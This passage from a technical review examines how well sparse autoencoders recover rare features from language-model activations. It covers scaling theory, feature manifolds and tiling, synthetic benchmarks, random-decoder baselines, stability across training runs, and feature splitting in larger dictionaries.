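Researchers would need SAEs of several sizes for the same layer, and good concept counts from a suitable corpus, to repeat the measurement on an open model. Newer collections of SAEs, such as Google's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), make this more practical. Existing studies of open models address parts of the result, but with different tests.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, studied an SAE with 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma-2b. If all its latents were alive and the Sonnet rule applied, its threshold would be about one token in 16,000. They measured how well the SAE covered tokens of different frequencies, though they did not look for a threshold. They trained one copy of the SAE further on general web text and another on passages from the same collection that a search system had matched to physics. For each latent, they found the ten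 tokens whose probability its decoder direction raised most. They then grouped the tokens in a set of physics papers by frequency and calculated what share of each group appeared on at least one latent's list.

The SAE trained on physics passages covered significantly more of the rare tokens, many of which were physics terms. The dictionary size was the same, so the training text changed which rare tokens the SAE covered. But a latent can make a word more likely without firing when the word appears, so these results aren't directly comparable to the share of concepts that had latents in Sonnet.

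Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for September 2024 reports a similar effect in Sonnet itself. Even the 34M SAE had few latents specific to biological weapons, and adding synthetic text on the subject to the SAE's training data produced more specific ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns that one SAE design may appear better than another only because its training data covered the tested concepts more fully.

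In GPT-2 SAEs, adding latents does not improve every concept's representation. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) measured how well a single latent from SAEs of different sizes could predict a known concept in each of eight labelled datasets. Accuracy did not rise consistently with dictionary size, and the pattern differed between datasets. The experiment did not order concepts by frequency, so it does not test the threshold rule. A larger dictionary could add latents for rare concepts while becoming worse at capturing a common concept in one latent.

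### A rare attribute in bird images

Klotz and colleagues describe a possible case of the same problem outside language. They trained SAEs on image representations from CLIP, a model that links images with text. One of their datasets contains bird photographs that people labelled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and the colour of each body part. For the attribute "purple underparts", they selected up to three latents that best matched the labels. None of the birds in the four images that activated those latents most strongly had purple underparts.

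They think the SAE failed to learn a dedicated latent for purple underparts because very few of the photographs show them, which left too little training signal. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single example, and they did not test it by adding more purple birds or by comparing many attributes of different frequencies. The SAE also had only 256 latents, so at least 56 of the labelled attributes would have had no latent of their own even if all the attributes had been equally common.

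Another of their examples suggests that rarity may not be the whole explanation. The latents that best matched "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds, but in three of the four top images the orange was on the underparts. The SAE had picked up the colour but not its position on the body. An attribute that combines a colour with a body part may be hard for a small SAE to isolate even when it is common, so "purple underparts" could have failed for this reason as well as its rarity.

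## Why would a dictionary learn common concepts first?

An SAE has a limited number of latents, and an error on a common feature adds to its training loss more often than an error on a rare one. A latent for a common feature therefore usually lowers the loss more, which may be why the Sonnet SAEs missed rare concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models this mathematically, with an SAE dividing N latents among a language model's features. If each feature needs only one latent, the best SAE covers the N most common features. If a feature can use many latents, a few common features may take nearly all N.

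### Dividing latents among features

In the model, every activation is a sum of features. Feature i is present on a fraction p_i of tokens. It may be a single direction or vary in several dimensions, like dates arranged in a circle. The SAE uses n_i latents for feature i, and these numbers add up to N.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath assume that each latent fires only when its own feature is present, that its decoder direction lies within the dimensions the feature occupies, and that different features occupy dimensions at right angles to one another. The loss then splits into a separate part for each feature. Errors on two features are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squares add up. The sparsity penalties also add up, because no latent serves two features. If L_i(n_i) is the average loss (error plus penalty) on a token where only feature i is present, the loss over all tokens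 is

L = p_1 L_1(n_1) + p_2 L_2(n_2) + … = Σ p_i L_i(n_i).

The best division of latents thus depends only on how common each feature is and how quickly extra latents lower its loss.

Real activations violate these assumptions. An activation in the open model Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so at most 4,096 features could be at right angles to one another. Superposition implies that there are many more. Feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases, also prevents the loss from splitting neatly. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath accept both problems to keep the calculation simple.

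### When one latent is enough

Suppose every feature is a single direction and has strength 1 whenever it is present. Without a latent for a feature that is present, the squared error is 1. With one latent, the error is zero and only the sparsity penalty λ remains, which is less than 1. A second latent for the same feature doesn't reduce the loss further.

The first latent for feature i therefore lowers the loss by p_i(1 − λ). If an SAE had a latent for a feature with frequency 0.001 but none for one with frequency 0.01, moving the latent to the more common feature would lower the loss by 0.009(1 − λ). Moves like this can lower the loss until the N latents cover the N most common features, so a dictionary of those features has the lowest loss. The argument works for any frequencies, whether or not they follow a power law.

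A power law determines how fast the loss falls as the dictionary grows. Let p_i = C i^(−s). The loss is the penalty on features that have a latent plus the error on those that don't:

L(N) = λ Σ_{i≤N} p_i + Σ_{i>N} p_i = λ Σ p_i + (1 − λ) Σ_{i>N} p_i

Only the last term depends on N. If s is greater than 1, an integral approximates its sum:

Σ_{i>N} C i^(−s) ≈ C N^(−(s−1)) / (s − 1)

The part of the loss that extra latents can remove therefore falls as N^(−(s−1)). At s = 1.5, using a hundred times as many latents cuts it tenfold. This may explain the power laws researchers observe when they plot SAE loss against the number of latents. When s is 1 or less, the sum over an endless list of features is infinite, and the sum over a finite list doesn't follow a power law in N.

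Frequency determines the order here only because the features are otherwise alike. If feature i has strength a_i, a latent for it lowers the loss by p_i(a_i² − λ). When λ is small, a latent for a feature twice as strong lowers the loss by the same amount at about a quarter of the frequency. Differences in strength could therefore help explain the gradual S-shaped curve in the Sonnet measurements.

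### The quanta hypothesis

The idea of learning separate items in order of frequency comes from a theory about language models themselves. As these models grow, their average loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power law in the number of parameters. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this curve is the average of many small jumps. According to its quanta hypothesis, predicting text requires a large set of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or not, it learns the most useful ones first, and how often it needs each one follows a power law. By the same sum as for the SAE, a model that has learned n quanta has a removable loss proportional to n^(−(s−1)). If all quanta need the same number of parameters, the loss falls with model size at this rate too.

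The loss falls more slowly with training data. If a model needs τ examples to learn a quantum, then T training examples are enough to learn the quanta with T p_k ≥ τ. The number of learned quanta grows as T^(1/s), so the loss falls as T^(−(s−1)/s). For an SAE with one latent per feature, the earlier estimate that training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents holds only if s = 1. At s = 1.5, ten times as many latents would need about 32 times as many tokens.

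Michaud and colleagues first tested the hypothesis on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. Subtask frequencies followed a power law with s = 1.4. Networks with more neurons or more data learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. They learned each one abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work when the data consist of separate tasks, but text may not have that structure.

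The evidence from text is weaker. Across six Pythia models, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, which would mean s = 1.083. To look for quanta directly, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients, meaning that similar changes to the model's parameters would improve the predictions. Many groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. On a plot of group size against rank, the slope was about −1.24, compared with the expected −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the expected slope but also with an s of 1.4.

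Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns is discrete. On most individual tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes, not in one jump. This could be because several quanta contribute to the same prediction, but the researchers acknowledge that smooth learning might be a simpler explanation. A sudden improvement also doesn't prove that learning was sudden. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models gradually built up internal features before they abruptly mastered a task.

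The predicted exponents don't always fit either. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which also treats skills as discrete, reports that the quanta model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The theory also predicts that if the exponent for model size is a, the exponent for data is a/(1 + a). *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) cites two analyses of Chinchilla, a large study of how language models scale. The original analysis found a size exponent of 0.34, which predicts a data exponent of 0.25, but the measured value was 0.28. A reanalysis found 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data, well above the predicted 0.26. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still builds a joint formula for model size and data on the theory.

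Superposition offers a rival explanation of the smooth curve. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes part of a language model's loss to interference between features, which falls in inverse proportion to the model's width. A wider model could then have a lower loss without learning anything new.

These criticisms matter less for SAEs than for language models. The SAE calculation requires features to be discrete in the finished model's activations, whether the language model learned them suddenly or gradually. A bigger problem is that some features may not be single directions.

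### Features that can use many latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath call a feature that varies in several dimensions a feature manifold. To see how an SAE handles one, they trained ReLU SAEs on points on a circle. The SAEs divided the circle into arcs, with each latent firing on one arc. Adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly until there were dozens, but this "tiling" doesn't necessarily make the SAE easier to interpret, and it uses up latents that could have represented rarer features.

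To calculate how many latents tiling would take, they adapted a result of Brill, who had studied how a neural network should divide its capacity among clusters of data of very different sizes. Suppose the loss on every feature falls as L(n) = n^(−β). One more latent for feature i lowers the total loss by about β p_i n_i^(−β−1). In the best division this gain is equal for all features, since otherwise moving a latent would help. It follows that

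n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = s/(1 + β).

Let K be the number of features that get at least one latent. The rarest of them has about one, so n_i ≈ (K/i)^γ, and the total is

N ≈ K^γ (1 + 2^(−γ) + 3^(−γ) + … + K^(−γ)).

If β is greater than s − 1, then γ is less than 1 and the sum in brackets grows as K^(1−γ)/(1 − γ). This gives K ≈ (1 − γ)N, so the number of features the SAE finds is proportional to its size. The loss falls as N^(−(s−1)), the same rate as with one latent per feature.

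If β is less than s − 1, then γ is greater than 1 and the sum approaches a constant, Z. Then K ≈ (N/Z)^(1/γ), which grows only as N^((1+β)/s), so the number of features per latent shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. The loss falls as N^(−β), mainly because the SAE tiles common features more finely.

For s = 1.5 and β = 0.05, γ is about 1.43, Z is about 2.9 and K grows as N^0.7. Increasing the number of latents tenfold therefore recovers only five times as many features, and the most common feature takes about a third of all latents. The gains from tiling are tiny, since halving the loss on one feature takes about a million times as many latents. But these gains can outweigh perfectly reconstructing a feature that almost never appears, because the SAE benefits every time the common feature occurs.

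A single common manifold can keep an SAE from finding many rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath simulated an SAE with s = 1.5 in which the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed just one latent. When β was far below s − 1, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

A β of 0.05 reproduces this result. With about 97 million latents on the manifold, one more would lower the loss by 2 × 10^(−10) times p_1, the frequency of the most common feature. A first latent for the 2.9-millionth feature would lower it by the same amount. The same formulas give the approximate number of features found at other sizes:

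| Latents | Every feature needs one latent | Only the most common feature is a manifold | Every feature is a manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 110,000 | 7,500 |
| 10 million | 10 million | 560,000 | 38,000 |
| 100 million | 100 million | 2.9 million | 190,000 |

Brill checked the underlying calculation on simulated clusters, using a method that predicts each point's value from its nearest neighbour. Of 2,000 random ways to divide the capacity, the best were consistent with the formula. However, Brill set each division directly, so the test doesn't show that ordinary training would find the best one.

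### Do real manifolds use so many latents?

The answer may depend on whether a feature varies in strength. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained SAEs on points from hollow spheres, where every point is equally far from the centre, so the feature always has the same strength. The loss fell gradually, and SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents on the higher-dimensional spheres. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was roughly 0.05.

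When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. The SAE probably used one latent for each direction along each axis, because a latent can take only positive values. The loss for JumpReLU SAEs stopped falling at the same point.

One possible reason is that the dot product that determines whether a latent fires grows with the length of the activation. On a circle of radius 1, a latent with a threshold of 0.9 fires only within 26 degrees of its direction. At radius 2, it fires within 63 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it never fires. Narrow arcs that fit together at one radius therefore overlap or leave gaps at another.

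Varying strength is the more realistic case, and Michaud, Gorton and McGrath think this result is probably the strongest argument against the tiling problem. If no feature had more than eight dimensions and each took at most 16 latents, an SAE with N latents would find at least N/16 features. They are less sure about manifolds that ripple through many additional dimensions, which might need more latents.

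They also looked for signs of tiling in trained SAEs. If many latents tile a circle, their decoder directions crowd together, so each has a cosine similarity close to 1 with its nearest neighbour. Few latents had such close neighbours in the SAEs they examined for Gemma 2 2B, which came from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), a large open collection. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97. But in the one they investigated, which had about 262,000 latents, the nearest neighbour of each such latent never activated across more than 250 million tokens. In SAEs for Inception-v1, an image model, a meaningful fraction of latents had very close neighbours, though these may be duplicates.

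This test is better at detecting tiled circles than tiled high-dimensional spheres. Ten thousand random directions in eight dimensions are typically about 20 degrees from their nearest neighbour, a cosine of 0.94. An SAE could therefore tile one such sphere with thousands of latents without any two having a cosine above 0.97.

### How steeply do feature frequencies fall?

In the model, tiling crowds out rare features only if s is greater than 1 + β. The frequencies of the features are unknown, so Michaud, Gorton and McGrath estimated s by ranking the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by firing frequency. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, the slope on log-log axes was −0.74 for the SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for the one with about 32,000.

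They write the power law as p_i ∝ i^(−(1+α)) and conclude that α is between about 0.5 and 0.7 if latents and features match one to one. This appears to be a mistake. The formula's slope is −(1 + α), so the measured slopes give α = −0.26 and α = −0.43. The frequency exponent s is then 0.74 and 0.57, not 1.5 to 1.7.

The correction leaves more latents for rare features. At s = 1.5 and β = 0.05, tiling would take most of the latents. If s is below 1, s − 1 is negative, so any non-negative β is larger than it and the number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. Even if every feature were a manifold with β = 0.05, there would be about 30 features per 100 latents at s = 0.74 and about 46 at s = 0.57. In the simulation with one manifold, the manifold would take about 25,000 of the 100 million latents at s = 0.74, instead of 97 million.

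But an s below 1 conflicts with the model's explanation of the power law in SAE loss, which requires s to be greater than 1. Either true feature frequencies fall more steeply than firing frequencies, or the power law has a different cause.

As a second and "highly speculative" estimate, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath suggest using the scaling exponents of language models. If SAE features are the same things as quanta, published exponents of 0.07 and 0.34 imply that s is 1.07 or 1.34. The estimates lead to very different predictions when β = 0.05:

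| Basis for the estimate | s | Features found if latents increase tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Firing frequencies in Gemma Scope | 0.57 and 0.74 | 10 times as many |
| Language-model scaling, lower exponent | 1.07 | about 9.6 times as many |
| Sizes of the groups of tokens in Pythia | 1.24 | about 7 times as many |
| Language-model scaling, higher exponent | 1.34 | about 6 times as many |
| Value used in the simulation | 1.5 | about 5 times as many |

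Firing frequencies are an unreliable guide to s, partly because tiling can make them much more even than the feature frequencies. If n_i latents share a feature and one of them fires each time it occurs, each fires with a frequency of p_i/n_i, so common features don't necessarily produce latents that fire often. When every feature is a manifold, with s = 1.5, β = 0.05 and 100 million latents, the most common feature found is about 80 million times as frequent as the rarest, but the firing frequencies of their latents differ by a factor of only 2.4.

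In the Gemma Scope curves, firing frequency falls about 30-fold over the measured ranks in one SAE and 14-fold in the other. This is evidence against extreme tiling of every feature, which would produce flatter curves, but some features could still be tiled. Absorption also distorts the curve by making general latents fire less often. Latents for combinations of features distort it too, because they fire less often than the individual features occur.

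Tiling also makes it harder to infer s from the Sonnet threshold. The earlier inference that s is close to 1 relied on there being one latent per concept. When β is less than s − 1, the rarest feature found has a frequency proportional to K^(−s), which falls as N^(−(1+β)). If β is small, the frequency falls almost as 1/N, whatever the value of s. A threshold that falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of latents is therefore consistent with either Zipf's law and no tiling or a steeper power law and a lot of tiling.

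Comparing SAEs of different sizes doesn't settle the matter either. Lieberum and colleagues measured firing frequencies in six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 9B, ranging from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents. As the number of latents grew, most of the distribution shifted towards lower frequencies. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) found the same shift between SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents for Llama-3.1-8B. They expected this because both sizes were limited to 50 active latents per token.

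The average firing frequency is L0 divided by the number of latents. As the number of latents grows, this average must fall from about one token in 655 to one in 2,600 in the Llama SAEs, and about 32-fold in the Gemma SAEs, which also had an L0 of about 50. The averages would fall by the same amount even if the additional latents only divided up common features.

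## How reliably are rare features recovered in controlled tests?

Researchers can measure how many rare features an SAE misses by testing it on artificial activations built from features they chose. In one such test, SAEs recovered few features other than the most common ones, but three of the four designs also failed when every feature was equally common. Without knowing the true features, researchers can instead train the same SAE twice from different random starting weights and check which latents reappear. Latents that fire very rarely match less closely between runs, though this doesn't necessarily make them wrong.

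### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated each one as a feature. Each artificial activation was the sum of, on average, about 20 features. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on these activations. Every SAE had exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true values, which are unknown for a real model.

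In one version of the test, feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 activations to 1 in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. The Matryoshka SAE found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

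In the other version, every feature appeared in 1 activation in 160. The TopK SAE now recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three still recovered almost none, so rarity can't be the only cause of their failure. Both versions had the same number of features, number of dimensions and average number of active features, so the change in TopK's recovery does show an effect of frequency. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit of 20 active latents per activation, which reduces the range of other solutions that training can find.

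### How good reconstruction can hide missing features

When features are about equally strong, each contributes to the variance roughly in proportion to its frequency. In the uneven version of the test, the most common 43% of features account for nearly 99% of all occurrences, so an SAE could miss the other 57% and still explain nearly 99% of the variance.

This doesn't fully explain the results for the other three SAEs, which explained 71% of the variance even though the most common 8% of features account for only about 55% of occurrences. The gap is much larger when all features are equally frequent. In that case, the three features that BatchTopK recovered account for 0.1% of occurrences, but the SAE explained about 67% of the variance, so most of its reconstruction came from latents that matched no feature.

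By a rough calculation, a dictionary of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions could explain about 92% of the variance without containing a single true feature. Any direction in that space has a cosine of about 0.35 with the nearest dictionary direction. Subtracting the best multiple of that nearest direction removes 0.35², or about 12%, of the activation's squared length. After 20 such steps, each using the direction closest to what is left, only about 0.88²⁰ = 8% remains. Ordinary SAEs choose all their latents in one step and would do worse, but they can also adjust their directions during training.

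The artificial test may exaggerate this problem. Its SAEs used 20 latents for 100 dimensions, while those that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B typically used 160 for 2,304 and so had much less freedom per dimension.

### A benchmark with related features

Those features were independent, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included relationships between features in SynthSAEBench. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about two-thirds of them form a hierarchy. A specific feature such as "dog" can fire only when its parent feature, such as "animal", fires, and features with the same parent cannot fire together. Features also have weak random correlations with one another. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

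Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1 and the decoder directions closest to the true features, although their reconstruction was poor. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed about equally well. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, much as in the calculation above, had the best reconstruction, but their latents matched the features badly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well.

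These scores are weak evidence about how well SAEs recover rare features. F1 is averaged over latents, and each latent is compared with its closest feature, so features without a latent don't lower the score. An SAE with 4,096 latents can score 0.88 even though at least 12,288 of the 16,384 features have no latent of their own. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which trained 35 SAEs on the same data, assumes that the latents learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. That is the best solution when each feature needs one latent, but Korznikov and colleagues' results show that training doesn't always find it.

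The benchmark's rarest features are also fairly common. Their intended frequency is about 1 in 2,000, so each appears roughly 100,000 times in the recommended 200 million training samples. By comparison, the concepts at the threshold in the Sonnet SAEs appeared at most once per million tokens.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench and got a different ranking. The TopK SAE had the highest average cosine with the true features, 0.64 at an L0 of 20, and the Matryoshka SAE had the lowest, 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, but both teams compared Matryoshka with BatchTopK and JumpReLU and reached opposite conclusions. This may be because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added a loss term to keep the Matryoshka latents alive, which helped most at low L0, while Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own experiment. Neither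 ranking is therefore reliable evidence of which design recovers the most features from a real model.

### Do rare features just need more training?

An SAE might miss a rare feature because it has no latent available for it, or because it hasn't finished learning. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) analyse the second possibility in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. Rarity slows learning in an SAE, as it does in toy models. In plain gradient training, if a feature is a hundred times rarer, its latent learns roughly a hundred times more slowly.

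Their alternative to an ordinary SAE, BeFOND, compensates by making larger updates to latents that are rarely active. They prove that this gives rare and common features the same learning rate close to the correct solution. On artificial activations, BeFOND detected rare features with few misses or false positives and needed far fewer training samples than ordinary SAEs. It also needed fewer than versions of itself without the correction, so the improvement doesn't come only from its different method of choosing active latents. Some rare features that ordinary SAEs miss may therefore be learnable with the same dictionary size. However, a direction estimated from a handful of occurrences will still be noisy, because the correction doesn't add examples.

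### Random baselines on real models

Researchers usually judge SAEs trained on real models by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE must learn much to score well. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The first version had a decoder frozen at random directions, and the second had a frozen random encoder. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

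For BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the average scores over three runs were:

| Version | Explained variance | Predicting a concept from one latent | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The prediction test uses concepts such as a text's language or a person's profession. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts about Paris stay the same.

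Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline matches them on every measure. Across all the layers and SAE types in their main experiment, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, better prediction in 21 and better editing in 20. The remaining differences could be real but too small to detect with only three runs per version.

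The soft-frozen version can also learn more than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with such a feature, and the scores fell to 0.64 for prediction and 0.68 for editing. These scores therefore don't show that an SAE has found the right directions, even for common concepts, and they hardly test rare ones.

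In the same tests, restricted TopK SAEs also scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. None of these scores measures how many of a model's features an SAE recovers, so they are not enough to support Korznikov and colleagues' inference that TopK's advantage on artificial data doesn't carry over to real models.

### Training the same SAE twice

If the data determined the latents completely, two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights would learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with TopK SAEs. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each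 time.

Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Two with about 33,000 latents each for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even with nine such Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in the other SAE fired on something unrelated.

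*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports a more optimistic figure, an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between paired decoder directions in TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. This average isn't directly comparable to 30% or 42%, which are shares of latents. But the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole difference, because the average cosine similarity in Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs was below 0.72. It was 0.72 for latents with the same partner in both pairings and 0.33 for the rest.

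The SAEs also differed. Song and colleagues tried several settings and reported the ones that gave the most consistent latents. Their Pythia SAEs had only about 16,000 latents, with 20 active on each token. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the dictionary or the number of active latents grows, and rises with longer training.

The number of latents active per token can greatly affect how many latents are stable across training runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m and called a latent stable if each of the other two runs had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. With 64 active latents per token, about 64% were stable, but with 256 only about 3% were. Most latents in the SAEs with 256 active latents rarely or never fired, but even among the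 rest only about 16% were stable.

### Are rare latents less stable?

Song and colleagues grouped the pairs from their Pythia TopK SAEs by firing frequency:

| Firings per million tokens | Pairs of latents | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Similarity varied widely within the rarest group, with a standard deviation of 0.28, so some rare latents reappeared almost exactly. The method may also exaggerate the trend. Song and colleagues group pairs by the lower of the two latents' firing frequencies, so a common latent with no real counterpart can end up in a rare group if it is paired with a leftover latent that seldom fires.

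Other results show a weaker relationship between frequency and recovery. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the most frequent latents tended to appear in all nine runs and the least frequent in only one, but many unmatched latents fired more often than the typical shared latent. Lim and colleagues tested whether firing frequency alone could separate stable latents from unstable ones. When they compared a random stable latent with a random unstable one, the stable latent fired more often only about 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. They could identify the stable latent about 82% of the time by measuring how close each latent's decoder direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Contrary to their expectations, latents closer to their neighbours were more stable.

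The studies conflict less than they seem to. Lim and colleagues excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. That cut-off would remove the two rarest groups in the table, where similarity is lowest. Frequency may therefore matter most for latents below the cut-off and much less for those above it.

Song and colleagues think rare latents are unstable because SAEs learn too few latents for rare features. They tested this by training an SAE with only 80 latents on 800 artificial features, split into ten equal groups whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. A group that was twice as common as another received about 2.5 times as many latents. But the features were directions in only 20 dimensions, where even a random direction has a cosine of about 0.67 with the closest of the 800 features. Many of the latents assigned to a group may therefore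 have resembled its features by chance.

### What instability does and doesn't show

An unstable latent can still closely match a true feature. In another artificial test, Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 equally common features. The latents that best matched the true features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to them, but the average similarity between runs was only 0.77. The SAE had learned several good approximations of the same feature, and different runs produced different ones.

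A group of latents can also be more reproducible than its members. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that unstable latents mostly respond to uncommon surface details of text, and that each contributes little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions. Together, though, they reflect low-dimensional structure that reappears from run to run, which each SAE divides into different directions. If a rare latent disappears in a second run, the information it carried may still be there, spread across other latents. Even so, researchers shouldn't treat a latent that disappears in this way as one of the model's basic units.

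Stability also doesn't prove that a latent matches a true feature. Two runs with the same training objective can produce the same error, such as merging two features that usually occur together. Paulo and Belrose, like Lim and colleagues, also trained every run on the same text in the same order, which probably makes latents easier to match. This could matter most for rare features. If one appears ten times in the training text, both runs learn it from the same ten examples, so their agreement doesn't show that an SAE trained on different text would find it.

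## Do larger dictionaries add rarer concepts or divide common ones?

In a larger SAE, some of the extra latents fire on concepts that smaller SAEs missed, while others take over part of what a single latent covered in a smaller SAE. Latents that divide a common concept leave less capacity for rarer ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a set of basic units. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that larger SAEs do recover such units, starting with the most common, if enough latents can be active at once. The conclusions conflict more than the data, because the two groups trained their SAEs differently and on different kinds of activations.

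### Feature splitting

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the term "feature splitting" in 2023, after training SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer language model. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a code that writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three. One fired mainly on letters in base64, one mainly on digits in base64, and one on base64 that encodes ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents.

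Such splits can reflect distinctions that affect the language model's predictions. Its tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into a single token, so a digit token in base64 is unlikely to be followed by another, and the digit latent lowers the probability of digits. Other splits are harder to explain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a simple two-way distinction about position in a sentence that was spread over at least ten latents in GPT-2 small. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme, and the sets hardly overlapped.

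The larger Sonnet SAEs both split concepts and add new ones. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in the 1M SAE, two in the 4M SAE and eleven in the 34M SAE. The two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents, but none of the nearest latents in the 1M SAE seemed related to earthquakes.

The number of San Francisco latents grew roughly in proportion to the number of alive latents, which rose from about 1 million to 2.7 million to 11.7 million, so San Francisco's share of the dictionary hardly changed. If every latent had split at this rate, splitting would have left no extra latents for new concepts such as earthquakes. But these two examples were hand-picked, so they don't show what share of the extra latents overall went to new concepts rather than splitting.

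### Moving latents from one SAE to another

Leask and colleagues measure this with a method they call stitching. They add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same layer and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it "novel". If the error rises, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already has, and they call it a "reconstruction latent". A reconstruction latent can replace similar latents in the smaller SAE.

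Testing every combination would take too long, so cosine similarity served as a shortcut. In SAEs for GPT-2 small, adding a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one tended to help if the latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, the best cut-off was 0.4.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE were novel compared with an SAE half its size. Adding them to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. One of them fired on "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

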